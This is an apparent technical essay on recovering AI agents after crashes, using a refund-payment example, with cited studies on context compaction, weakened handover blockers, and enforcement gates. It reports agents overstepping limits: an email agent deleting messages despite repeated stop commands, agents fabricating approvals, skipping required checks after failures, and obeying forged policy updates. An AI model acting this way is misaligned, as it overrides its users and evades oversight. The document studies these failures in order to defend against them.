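If the refund agent crashes on Friday evening and its successor starts on Monday, the key for refund 17 may have expired. Stripe's older interface treats a request with an expired key as new, so even a correctly built harness could pay the refund twice. The log should therefore record when the predecessor first sent each request, and the harness should not resend it after the service's time limit. Stripe advises against retrying an unresolved request after that, with either the old key or a new one. Someone should look up the payment instead, and contact Stripe if the records don't settle whether it went through.

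The second half of Li's proof can fail too. Stripe's older interface saves the first result, even if it was a 500 error, and returns it whenever the request is repeated. The key still prevents a second payment, but repeating the request will never produce a confirmation. Stripe may later repair the failed operation and send a separate notice of what it created. The harness can match that notice to the right refund only if it included its own reference, such as the refund number, in the original request.

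If the first request is still running when the second arrives, Stripe reports a conflict. The harness should wait and try again with the same key. A model might misinterpret the conflict as a problem with the key and generate a new one, which could start a second payment.

Sometimes the successor needs to change a request, for instance because refund 17 had the wrong card number. The changed request needs a new key, which the harness may issue only after someone has established that the original request neither succeeded nor is still running.

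### Actions that accept no key

Many services offer no keys. In LIMBO's standard setup, which Li modelled on real services, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key.

Sometimes an action that is unsafe to repeat can be replaced with one that is harmless to repeat, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed" instead of adding a comment that it is closed. Some services also accept conditional changes, such as "close this ticket if it is still open". Developers can often choose such tools before anything fails.

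Otherwise the successor has to look for the effect, and an out-of-date lookup can lead to duplicates. When agents in LIMBO checked after a lost reply and then sent the request again, 0.8 percent of episodes ended in a duplicate if the lookup was always current, compared with 13.4 percent if it lagged. The harness can make the search easier by putting the refund number in every payment note or email.

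Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this checking for the agent. After an unclear result, it checks for the intended effect and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Only "false" permits another attempt. The wrapper checks for the complete effect, because an invoice record may exist without its amount. An engineer has to write a check for each kind of action. The researchers report fewer duplicates in tests of one model on two tasks. They describe the protection without keys as best effort.

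Li tested a similar wrapper and found little benefit for strong models, which already check whether an action took effect. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved exactly-once results in 77 percent of episodes with faults, with or without the wrapper. A more elaborate version, which told the model that the wrapper would check before any retry, made GPT-6 Sol do worse on late requests. The model asked the operator about them in 3 percent of episodes instead of 12, and its duplicate rate on them rose from 50 to 71 percent. A harness should not tell a model that a check will settle something it can't.

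When a lookup can't show whether an action took effect and nobody knows how late a request may be, a person has to decide. Li's simulated operator always knew the answer, but a real one may learn only that the bank has no record yet.

### Undoing an action

Sometimes the successor discovers that an action took effect when it should not have. If the predecessor paid a customer twice, an idempotency key can no longer prevent the duplicate, and the remaining option is to take another action that makes up for the extra payment.

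Database researchers developed this idea for long jobs. A database transaction normally completes as a whole or leaves no trace, and to ensure this the database usually locks the records involved until the end. If a transaction takes hours, everybody else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, propose splitting such a job into smaller transactions *T*₁ to *Tₙ*. Each has a compensating transaction, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, that undoes it, except that the last may not need one. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

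- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ*, when the job finishes
- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, when it stops after step *j*

In their example, a customer books seats on several flights. To cancel one booking, the system subtracts one from the number of reserved seats. It can't restore the old number, because other customers have booked and cancelled in the meantime.

Compensation therefore does not erase what happened. In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the transaction had never run. LIMBO's grading likewise counts a duplicate when an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, since "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have become overdrawn before the refund arrived.

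In a saga, each step is a database transaction, so the system knows which steps took effect and need compensation. Nobody knows whether refund 17 took effect. If the successor charges the customer $120 to reverse a refund that never went out, the customer loses $120. arc42's *Saga pattern* lists a similar failure, in which a delayed charge goes through after the system has refunded it. Anyone compensating for an action therefore has to establish its outcome first.

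Garcia-Molina and Salem also note that a saga needs its program code after a crash, because the system must be able to run either the remaining steps or the compensating ones. An agent usually has no compensating code unless an engineer has written some, so a successor would have to improvise the compensation. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation can fail partway through and recommends making its steps idempotent. Reversing refund 17 would therefore need a stored key separate from the refund's.

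After a failure, the system can undo all the completed steps or carry out the missing ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem call these backward recovery and forward recovery. Forward recovery suits the refund task, because the first 16 refunds were correct. It is the only option when a completed step can't be undone, such as sending an email, so arc42 advises against placing such a step early in a saga, where a later failure might require undoing it.

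### What a key does not check

Suppose refund 17 never went out, and while the agent was down the company discovered that the customer's claim was false. The stored key still works, so if the successor's harness resends the request, the payment service will pay the $120 exactly once.

Refund 23 also has a key. If the successor sends the refund before the fraud check is finished, the duplicate check will let it through, because it hasn't been paid before. A key only prevents an action from happening twice. Whether the action is still allowed depends on instructions, checks and approvals that the payment service has no record of.

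## Carrying standing instructions across a summary

The refund agent has a standing instruction to ask before paying any refund above $200. A successor may never receive that instruction if a summary has replaced the part of the history that contained it.

Standing instructions can be lost even if nobody summarises anything at the takeover. If the predecessor's context window filled up before the crash, the checkpoint already contains a summary, and restoring it exactly will not bring back what that summary left out.

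### Where a rule can live

| Where the rule is | After compaction | In a successor |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Unchanged | Present in the same model; another model may have learned something different |
| The system prompt | Normally unchanged | Present if the new harness sends the same prompt |
| The conversation | Present only if the summary includes it | Present only if the successor receives the original message or a summary that includes it |
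| A memory file | Present if the harness loads the file again | Present if the new harness loads the same file |
| Enforcing software | Unchanged | In force if the new harness has the same rule |

Training covers general norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, but not one company's $200 threshold. A rule like that has to go in one of the other four places.

Harnesses differ in what they summarise. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, keeps the system messages and the task's input messages and summarises the rest. OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, keeps the system prompt but summarises the user's opening message along with everything else. A rule in the user's opening message would therefore survive in Inspect, but in OpenCode it would survive only if the summary included it.

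Memory files are safer, with exceptions. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the instruction file in the project's main folder from disk, so its rules return word for word. Other rules apply only to certain subfolders or file types, and Claude Code loads them when the agent opens a matching file. According to Anthropic, compaction summarises these with the rest of the conversation, and Claude Code reloads them only when the agent next opens a matching file. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that a helper agent started by Claude Code normally loads the project's instruction file but receives none of the conversation. A successor started without the transcript would be in the same position.

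A typed rule can disappear even when software checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a setting in which an automatic classifier, instead of a person, reviews Claude Code's actions. If a user types "don't push until I review", the classifier blocks matching actions, but compaction may remove the message, and both the agent and the classifier would then lose the rule. For a lasting guarantee, Anthropic recommends a permission rule. An "ask" rule makes the program prompt a person before the action, and a "deny" rule blocks it.

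### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an email inbox to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act on a user's accounts. The software blogger Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident. Yue asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept going. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

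Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but the real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Yue's own account fits how compaction works, but it does not explain why the agent carried on after the new messages telling it to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation under controlled conditions. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, could read and delete emails in an inbox of 460 messages. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The user then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." The researchers continued each of 20 runs five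 times, with a different neutral message each time, which gave 100 sessions.

No agent deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, although the prompt has a section for the user's constraints. In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had left out the instruction. The 30 percent figure is a rough estimate because each summary was used in five sessions, so there were 20 summaries in total.

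When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may have contributed, since at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which left the successor with a task that conflicted with the user's instruction.

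### What summaries leave out

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues put a rule in the user's first message of a long conversation, summarised the conversation by various methods and checked whether the summary still contained the rule. They used 15 rules, such as showing a draft before sending anything, across ordinary chat, tool use and research conversations. On average, the summaries kept 17 percent of the rules.

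The results behind that average vary widely. Two of the methods, which shorten text without writing a summary, kept almost none of the rules. Excluding those two, the average is still only about 23 percent. GPT-5.4-mini, using OpenClaw's prompt, kept 98 percent of the rules in research conversations but 7 percent in chats that moved between many subjects. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one kind of task will work on another.

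Several things affected a rule's chances:

- **Length:** in tool-use conversations, the better methods kept about 90 percent of rules when the conversation had 10,000 tokens, and far fewer at 100,000.
- **Position:** with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36 percent survived from the first message of a tool-use conversation, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message.
- **Emphasis:** starting a rule with "This is an important constraint:" raised its survival from 24 to 38 percent in the same setup.
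- **The summary prompt:** explicitly asking the summarising model to preserve such rules helped, but two models still kept only 25 and 38 percent in chats.

The $200 instruction is therefore in a bad position, because the user gave it at the start of a long task.

Stronger models also lose rules when they summarize. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used OpenCode to run agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The table shows the average number of these rules missing from each successive summary.

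| Summary | Rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. All of them had a prompt asking for constraints that should persist.

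Some agents in the study cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't have caused them to start. Among the models with enough data, the two with the largest context windows had nearly the same task scores however often the harness compacted, because the agents could reread their own files. An operator who watches only the results would see no sign that the rules were missing.

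Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave agents 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It lost only 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent can continue without remembering a prohibition, but it may then do something the user ruled out.

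In the refund task, too, the successor can rebuild a missing list of unpaid refunds from other records, but not a missing $200 instruction.

### How often a lost rule leads to a violation

A missing rule does no harm if the agent would have behaved well anyway. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often an agent goes on to break the rule. In each episode, the agent receives a company rule, does some routine work and then is asked to do something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks with seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 episodes.

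No model broke a rule when the full history was in view. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30 percent overall, ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received a rule did the forbidden thing in 47 percent of episodes.

Chen then compared summaries that kept the rule with summaries that lost it, using five of the models. The models violated the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where the summary lost it. A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Such judges sometimes disagreed, but a majority vote of three gave nearly the same split on a smaller sample.

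An experiment with GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule in 60 percent of episodes when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given a long, unshortened history, so length alone was not the cause.

The damage depended heavily on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
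|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Get approval for purchases above $100 | 43 |
| Send status reports through a set channel | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | 33 |
| Do not destroy production data | 14 |
| Do not read a private access key | 10 |
| Do not disclose a social security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

The rise averaged 50 points for the five local rules and 6 for the four general safety norms. Models often refuse to break the general norms without a reminder because of their training, but that training does not include this company's rule requiring approval above $100. An operator who tests a successor only with obviously dangerous requests may therefore conclude that it is safe even though it has lost every local rule. The purchase rule is the closest to the refund agent's instruction.

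Chen also varied where the local rules were placed, using three of the models. Compaction didn't increase violations when a rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Chen's harness summarised the memory entry with everything else, whereas Claude Code reloads its main instruction file, so the memory result doesn't contradict Anthropic's description of its instruction files.

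The 30 percent figure depends on the short summaries Chen chose. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. A harness that allows longer summaries should preserve the rule more often at first, but the losses accumulate with repeated compaction. In a further test, the violation rate reached 78 percent after four rounds.

### When one model summarises and another acts

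In a takeover, the model that wrote the summary may not be the one that acts on it. Chen tested this by having three models write summaries and then having each model act on every summary. The table shows how often the acting agent broke one of the five local rules.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
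| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looks very reliable when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in about half the episodes when it worked from either of the other models' summaries. Its good record came mainly from writing summaries that retained the rules, and it would lose that advantage as a successor working from another model's summary.

Chen's results strongly support the conclusion that violations depend on the summarising model, but not the conclusion that the acting model makes no difference. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude. Each cell covers only 15 episodes, so small differences mean little. An operator should test the pair of models that a takeover would use, including any cheaper model that writes the summaries. An attacker can also make the summarising model drop a rule by planting an instruction to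 omit it in a document.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The repair is to stop relying on the summary for rules. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the harness does four things:

1. It stores the exact words of each rule in a separate record.
2. It compacts the rest of the history as usual.
3. It adds the stored rules back word for word.
4. It checks that the new context still contains them.

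With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main experiment. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99 percent of permitted actions, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

The harness can copy rules from a policy file, but a user may also state a rule halfway through a message about something else, and that rule has to be identified first. Wang and colleagues use a small language model to find such rules. It reads each user message as it arrives, along with the agent's previous reply to help interpret phrases like "do that going forward". When it finds a lasting rule, it records a one-sentence version and a short quotation as evidence. The harness adds the list of rules after every summary.

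This extractor kept between 90 and 95 percent of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation. The acting model then had to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it. It chose correctly 54 percent of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list added.

In the same test, the model chose correctly only 59 to 71 percent of the time when it had the full conversation, with the rule in the first message. A rule 100,000 tokens back has much less influence than one at the end. When the new harness restores a whole transcript, it should therefore add a fresh copy of the rules at the end, even if nothing is missing.

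An extractor can also run after a crash if the log contains the user's original messages. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it took at most 13 seconds for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

### Where the repair falls short

The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as waiting for approval, and kept 88 percent of them. It is instructed to ignore doubtful cases, which keeps passing remarks off the list but can lose a loosely phrased rule. Chen's method also needs a rule that can be quoted, so neither method covers unstated expectations.

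Wang and colleagues' extractor doesn't handle changes to a rule, because it only adds to its list. If the manager raises the threshold from $200 to $300, the list will contain both amounts. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. The record therefore needs to show which rule replaced which, and the harness should add back only the current one.

An agent may also accept a change that nobody authorised. Chen tested pinned rules against a recent message disguised as a policy update from the operator, and violations rose from 0 to 17 percent. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no message could override reduced them only to 10 percent. As long as real and forged updates both arrive as text in the conversation, the model can't reliably tell them apart. Real changes need to reach the harness another way, for example through a settings page that only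 the manager can use.

Finally, an agent can have the rule in its context and still break it, as in the 13 inbox sessions where the user had just repeated the instruction. Chen's agents never broke a pinned rule in the main experiment, but each made only one decision after compaction. The inbox agents kept working through hundreds of emails and had many chances to break the rule. Their task is closer to paying the 23 remaining refunds.

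### Protecting the $200 instruction

For the refund task, the harness should store the instruction when the user gives it, with these details:

- the exact words, "ask before paying any refund above $200"
- who gave the instruction and when
- which task it covers
- whether it is still in force, and what replaced it if not

The record belongs in the same persistent storage as the log, so that it survives the crash. When the successor takes over, its harness loads the current entry and places it after the restored history or summary. The harness does this again after every later compaction, because the context window could fill while the successor works through the 23 refunds.

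This also gives some protection against a false rule like the one in the customer's email about refund 9. The extractor takes rules only from the user's own messages, and the email came through a tool, so the false rule would not enter the record. The successor might still read the email in the old history and treat the rule as valid.

The harness should therefore also check for a matching approval before each payment above $200. This check is easy to code because the rule contains a number. An instruction to be generous to loyal customers would be much harder to code and would have to remain as text.

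Even with this check in place, the successor needs the written instruction to ask the manager. Without it, the successor may look for another way to pay when the harness blocks a payment, such as splitting a $320 refund into two of $160.

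## Keeping required checks in force after the handover

The $200 instruction applies to every refund, so the harness can store it once and show it to each successor. The hold on refund 23 should end when the company's fraud team finishes its check. Until then, the hold must continue to stop the payment after a successor takes over.

### Mentioned but no longer blocking

Suppose the successor's notes contain the line "Refund 23: fraud check outstanding, to be completed in due course." A search for missing information would find nothing wrong, because the line mentions the check. But the wording makes the check sound like paperwork, so a successor with 23 refunds left could pay this one first and run the check later.

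*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a condition that the next agent can still read about from one that still restricts what it does. In the paper's example, a reviewer finds that a vendor summary needs a security approval before it can leave the company, and that the approval is missing. The model writing the handover describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

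Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for the wider problem of rules losing their force as agents summarise and delegate. They say a rule has force if it is available when the agent acts, it is attached to the authority the agent is using, it can be tested against what the action would do, and someone can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. The line about refund 23 meets only the first requirement.

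To measure the loss, Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. Each episode had three stages:

1. A reviewer with the full record identified the unmet condition, or blocker.
2. A model wrote a handover.
3. A separate model call, the executor, chose an action from a fixed list. It saw the handover and the goal but not the full policy.

In every episode, the reviewer identified the blocker correctly and the permissions stayed the same. The researchers varied how the handover treated the blocker. They counted the blocker as deactivated if the handover turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out information the next agent needed to act on it.

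| Treatment of the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with its structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Set beside a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Placed after an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
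| Summarised several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Leaving the problem to the next agent led to the most forbidden actions. This replaces a named duty with an optional check, such as "confirm fraud status if needed". Repeated summarising damaged nearly every handover but led to about half as many forbidden actions, so the number of forbidden actions is a poor measure of how much a handover has lost. The blocker survived every time it came before the plan, which suggests listing holds before the refunds still to pay.

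The tasks are synthetic, and a single model call simulated each chain of summaries. The executor also had instructions not to stop for mere caveats, so a more suspicious agent might do better. Results varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 58 percent of episodes when it reasoned at length before answering. The experiment shows which kinds of handover are risky, but its percentages are not estimates for deployed agents.

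### A four-field record for refund 23

Sun and colleagues describe a blocker with four fields. For refund 23, they could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not pay refund 23 |
| Prerequisite | The fraud check on refund 23 has passed |
| Who can resolve it | The fraud team |
| Permitted fallback | Leave it unpaid, ask the fraud team for the result and continue with the other refunds |

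To test the record, the researchers added some or all of the fields to 64 handovers and ran each version through two executor setups. Each row below covers 128 runs, except the last, which covers 384 because it combines three versions, each missing a different field.

| Added to the handover | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
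| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |

The stop status accounted for most of the effect. In a related test with newly written handovers, adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4 percent. A model could easily write "Fraud check not yet done" in a list of open items, but that states only the prerequisite. The other fields still matter once the successor has stopped, because they specify what it is waiting for, whom to ask and what it may do meanwhile.

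The wording also has to be explicit. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, studied handovers containing private facts and phrases that limited their use. When models summarised these handovers in 25 words, they dropped between 25 and 39 percent of the limiting phrases but almost none of the facts needed for the task. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini disclosed a protected fact in 35 of 48 cases when the handover used a vague phrase such as "use discretion", but in only 2 of 48 when it explicitly called the fact confidential. A structured list of who could receive each fact reduced disclosures to zero, but reversing the list's contents raised them to 44 of 48. "Do not pay" is therefore better than "handle with care", but a list with the wrong contents can be as bad as no list.

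A crashed agent can't write a handover, so the harness has to record the hold when it begins and store that record with the log. It has to record the predecessor's refusal to pay refund 31 in the same way.

### When a good action hides a bad record

Sun and colleagues also tested the same 64 handovers without repairing them, instead telling the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, and a stricter prompt reduced it to zero. However, 95.3 percent of the handovers still contained a deactivated blocker.

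In the refund task, a successor with such a prompt might decline to pay refund 23 and then crash. The second successor would receive the same weak line about an outstanding check. If its harness doesn't include the prompt, or its model follows the prompt less reliably, it may pay the refund. An operator who looked only at payments would have concluded from the first successor's correct behaviour that the handover worked. The authorisation prompt is still worth having as a second safeguard, but somebody also has to repair the record.

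Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, found a similar pattern when agents delegated work to other agents. Each of their 600 office tasks reserves some actions for the user. In one, agents must prepare vendor payments but may not issue any until the user approves. When GPT-5.6 Sol directed copies of itself, the user's limits weakened or disappeared in nearly half of the tasks, but agents took a reserved action in only 1.0 percent. When the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano replaced the agents carrying out the work, the limits disappeared about as often, but agents took a reserved action in 24.9 percent of tasks.

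The poor handovers had gone unnoticed because the stronger model acted with restraint anyway. A takeover can also replace a stronger model with a weaker one, for example when an outage forces the operator to use a cheaper model. Testing only the first model would not reveal the danger.

### Where the record should live

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of preserving the user's limits. In one, a separate component derived a policy from the original request, stored it away from the working agents and checked every tool call against it. In the other, agents passed the policy to one another and could narrow it but not widen it.

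Passing it along prevented all unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed it too much, which blocked up to 54.5 percent of the tool calls the task required and reduced completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The central policy reduced completion by an average of only 1.6 points but let some unauthorised actions through.

A central record also suits the hold on refund 23, because no agent has to restate it. But the record can't be drawn only from the original request, because the hold began after the task did. The record has to accept additions, and the successor has to use the current version. If the fraud team put refund 30 on hold after the last checkpoint, a successor working from the checkpoint's list would find only the hold on refund 23. Li and colleagues propose giving the stored rules a version number and refusing any important action based on an outdated version.

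A structured record doesn't ensure compliance by itself. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents synthetic business decisions with two mandatory requirements. When agents using the small model Qwen3-8B passed the requirements on as ordinary text, 62.5 percent of final decisions broke a requirement, even without an attacker. A structured format reduced this only to 56.2 percent.

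The researchers then had the model copy each requirement word for word and write a condition for it that code could test. Code signed the list to make changes detectable, and later compared the final decision with it. Violations fell to 14.6 percent, but the system refused to act in 39.6 percent of runs and reached a correct decision no more often than with the structured format alone. With the larger gpt-oss-20b, the structured format already had few violations, and the checked list did slightly worse than that format.

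With Qwen3-8B, the remaining violations came from errors in the list, and there were none when the researchers supplied a correct list. If a model reads the fraud team's email and records a hold on refund 32 instead of 23, a signature will protect the wrong number. The fraud team's system should therefore write the refund number to the record without a model in between.

### When the check itself fails

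Even with a correct record, the successor may be unable to get the fraud check done, because the outage that stopped its predecessor may also have taken down the fraud service. *The Detour Is the Danger* measured what agents do when a protective step fails, in 756 runs of seven models on 12 kinds of task. Some tasks required a backup before the agent changed a file, and others a scan before an upload or an access check before a database query.

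The researchers made the protective service fail in some runs and introduced failures at random in others. They counted a run as a downgrade if the agent met a failure and then continued without the required protection. This happened in 41 of 249 runs with targeted failures and 9 of 247 with random ones. The difference is partly because agents encountered the two kinds of failure at different rates. The agent still finished the task in 39 of the 50 downgraded runs, so a test of task success would have passed those 39.

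Agents also skipped protections in 33.5 percent of normal runs, when nothing had failed. GPT-4.1 mini had no downgrades after a targeted failure, but in 25 of its 36 runs it worked without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protections in all 36 of its runs. Some of the models are old, including GPT-4o mini from 2024, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

Clear error messages didn't solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment, agents continued without protection in 68 runs even after a verification tool had given them genuine evidence that the check had not succeeded. An attacker could also cause the failure by using up a limit on requests to a scanning service that several programs share. A customer who had made a false claim would have a reason to do this to the fraud service.

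### Attaching the requirement to the payment

The proposed defence, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to an effect instead of to a sequence of tools. For refund 23, the requirement would be that no money leaves until the refund has a valid fraud clearance. The successor could get the clearance from a second fraud service if the operator accepts that service as equivalent. The same requirement would apply if the successor tried to pay through another tool.

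ARGUS has three parts:

- **The Security Obligation Manager** looks up what each action requires in rules the operator has written, and tracks the evidence. Calling a checking tool doesn't count as evidence, but a successful result does. The evidence applies only to what the tool checked, so editing a file after a scan makes the scan invalid. For a refund, the operator could similarly tie a fraud clearance to the card number and amount.
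- **The Recovery Plan Validator** tests an agent's alternative plan in isolation before anything real happens. For file changes, it works on copies. It accepts a plan that backs up a file and then changes it, but rejects the reverse order, because the backup would no longer contain the original. An accepted plan can run only once, and only if the relevant state has not changed.
- **The Effect Enforcement Controller** checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, including actions outside any submitted plan. If one step of a plan fails, it stops the rest and reports what has already happened. An optional layer also rejects permissions that have expired or that someone has withdrawn.

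The ARGUS evaluation used 864 runs with four models to compare agents with no defence, agents whose actions ARGUS could only block, and agents that also received guidance on legitimate ways to continue. There were 97 losses of protection without a defence and none in the 576 runs with either version of ARGUS. A working gate should prevent all such losses if every sensitive action passes through it, so the completion rates are more informative.

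When the protective service failed, blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when guidance was added. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly everything without guidance, and Qwen Plus gained little from it. Comparing these figures with those for undefended agents would make blocking look more harmful than it is, because undefended agents completed some tasks they should not have. Without a defence, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of them with the required protection.

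When the harness blocks refund 23, it should therefore return all four fields of the record, not just an error. The fields would show that the successor can leave the refund unpaid, contact the fraud team and continue with the other refunds. If there is no legitimate way to clear the refund, leaving it unpaid is the correct result.

ARGUS depends on every sensitive action passing through it, on operators writing correct rules, and on nothing changing between the last check and the action. Khan's SoundGate also depends on every sensitive action passing through it.

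### How this compares with a database

Databases have long applied rules to the changes that programs make. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a payroll database in which every employee must have a unique number. This rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever a transaction commits. Once a programmer has declared it, the database enforces it for every program that writes to the data, including a replacement program that has no record of the rule.

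Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) argue in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* that AI agents make such rules more important. Many companies keep the rules in application code, but agents may write to the database directly, using code generated for a single task. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to write database updates 60 times without stating the rules, and none of the updates included a check. In another 60 trials they stated six rules, and 55 of the updates included some kind of check.

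Many of these checks were still unsafe. In 40 trials, an update that would break a rule would do nothing and report no error, so an agent might think it had succeeded and record refund 23 as paid. In 15 trials, the update would report an error, but this kind of check can miss a change that another program makes at the same moment, unless the code also prevents such conflicts.

An operator can use a database rule to enforce the hold on refund 23. The harness would keep open holds in one table and payment requests in another, and the database would reject any payment request for a refund with an open hold. The harness would send only the requests the database accepted. The same rule would cover each new hold once it was added to the table, so nobody would need to write another.

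Because the rule involves two tables, most databases can't enforce it with their standard constraints. An engineer can instead write a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever the data changes. But if the fraud team adds a hold at the same moment as the harness adds a payment request, each transaction's check may run before the other's change is visible, and both may commit. To prevent this, both transactions can lock the entry for refund 23 before running their checks.

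According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS*, a transaction can postpone some checks until it commits. This is safe because the database can still undo the whole transaction if a check fails. But it can't undo a payment made by an outside service, so the harness must finish the check and commit the request before it contacts the service. A hold that arrives after that may be too late to stop the payment.

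Finally, a hold marked "cleared" in the database doesn't prove that anyone carried out a proper fraud check. If the successor can change the hold's status itself, it can lift the hold without one. Only the fraud team or its system should be able to clear the hold.

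## Deciding which permissions the successor receives

Only the fraud team should be able to clear the hold on refund 23, so the successor must not receive the fraud team's access. Crash recovery theory has no rule for what access the successor should receive, so somebody has to decide. Elnozahy and colleagues require that the restored state could have occurred in a correct run. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 1 p.m., the company withdraws the agent's access to the payment service at 2 p.m., and the process dies at 3 p.m. The agent did have that access at 1 p.m., so the requirement allows restoring it, although this would undo the company's decision.

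The theory doesn't cover permissions because companies keep a conventional program's permissions outside its memory, in their records of who may do what. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. In the refund task, the grant is the manager's order to pay the 40 listed refunds, up to $5,000.

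### How Hadoop and Kubernetes handle a replacement

Hadoop runs large data-processing jobs across many machines, and its YARN component decides which machine runs what. A process called the application master directs each job. According to Apache Hadoop's *YARN Application Security*, YARN runs each job with the identity, and therefore the access rights, of the user who launched it.

When an application master fails, YARN can start a new attempt with its own number. The job and its owner stay the same, but the attempt gets a new token for communicating with YARN. YARN also recreates the token that clients use to contact the application master, according to an Apache Hadoop developer's comment on the code.

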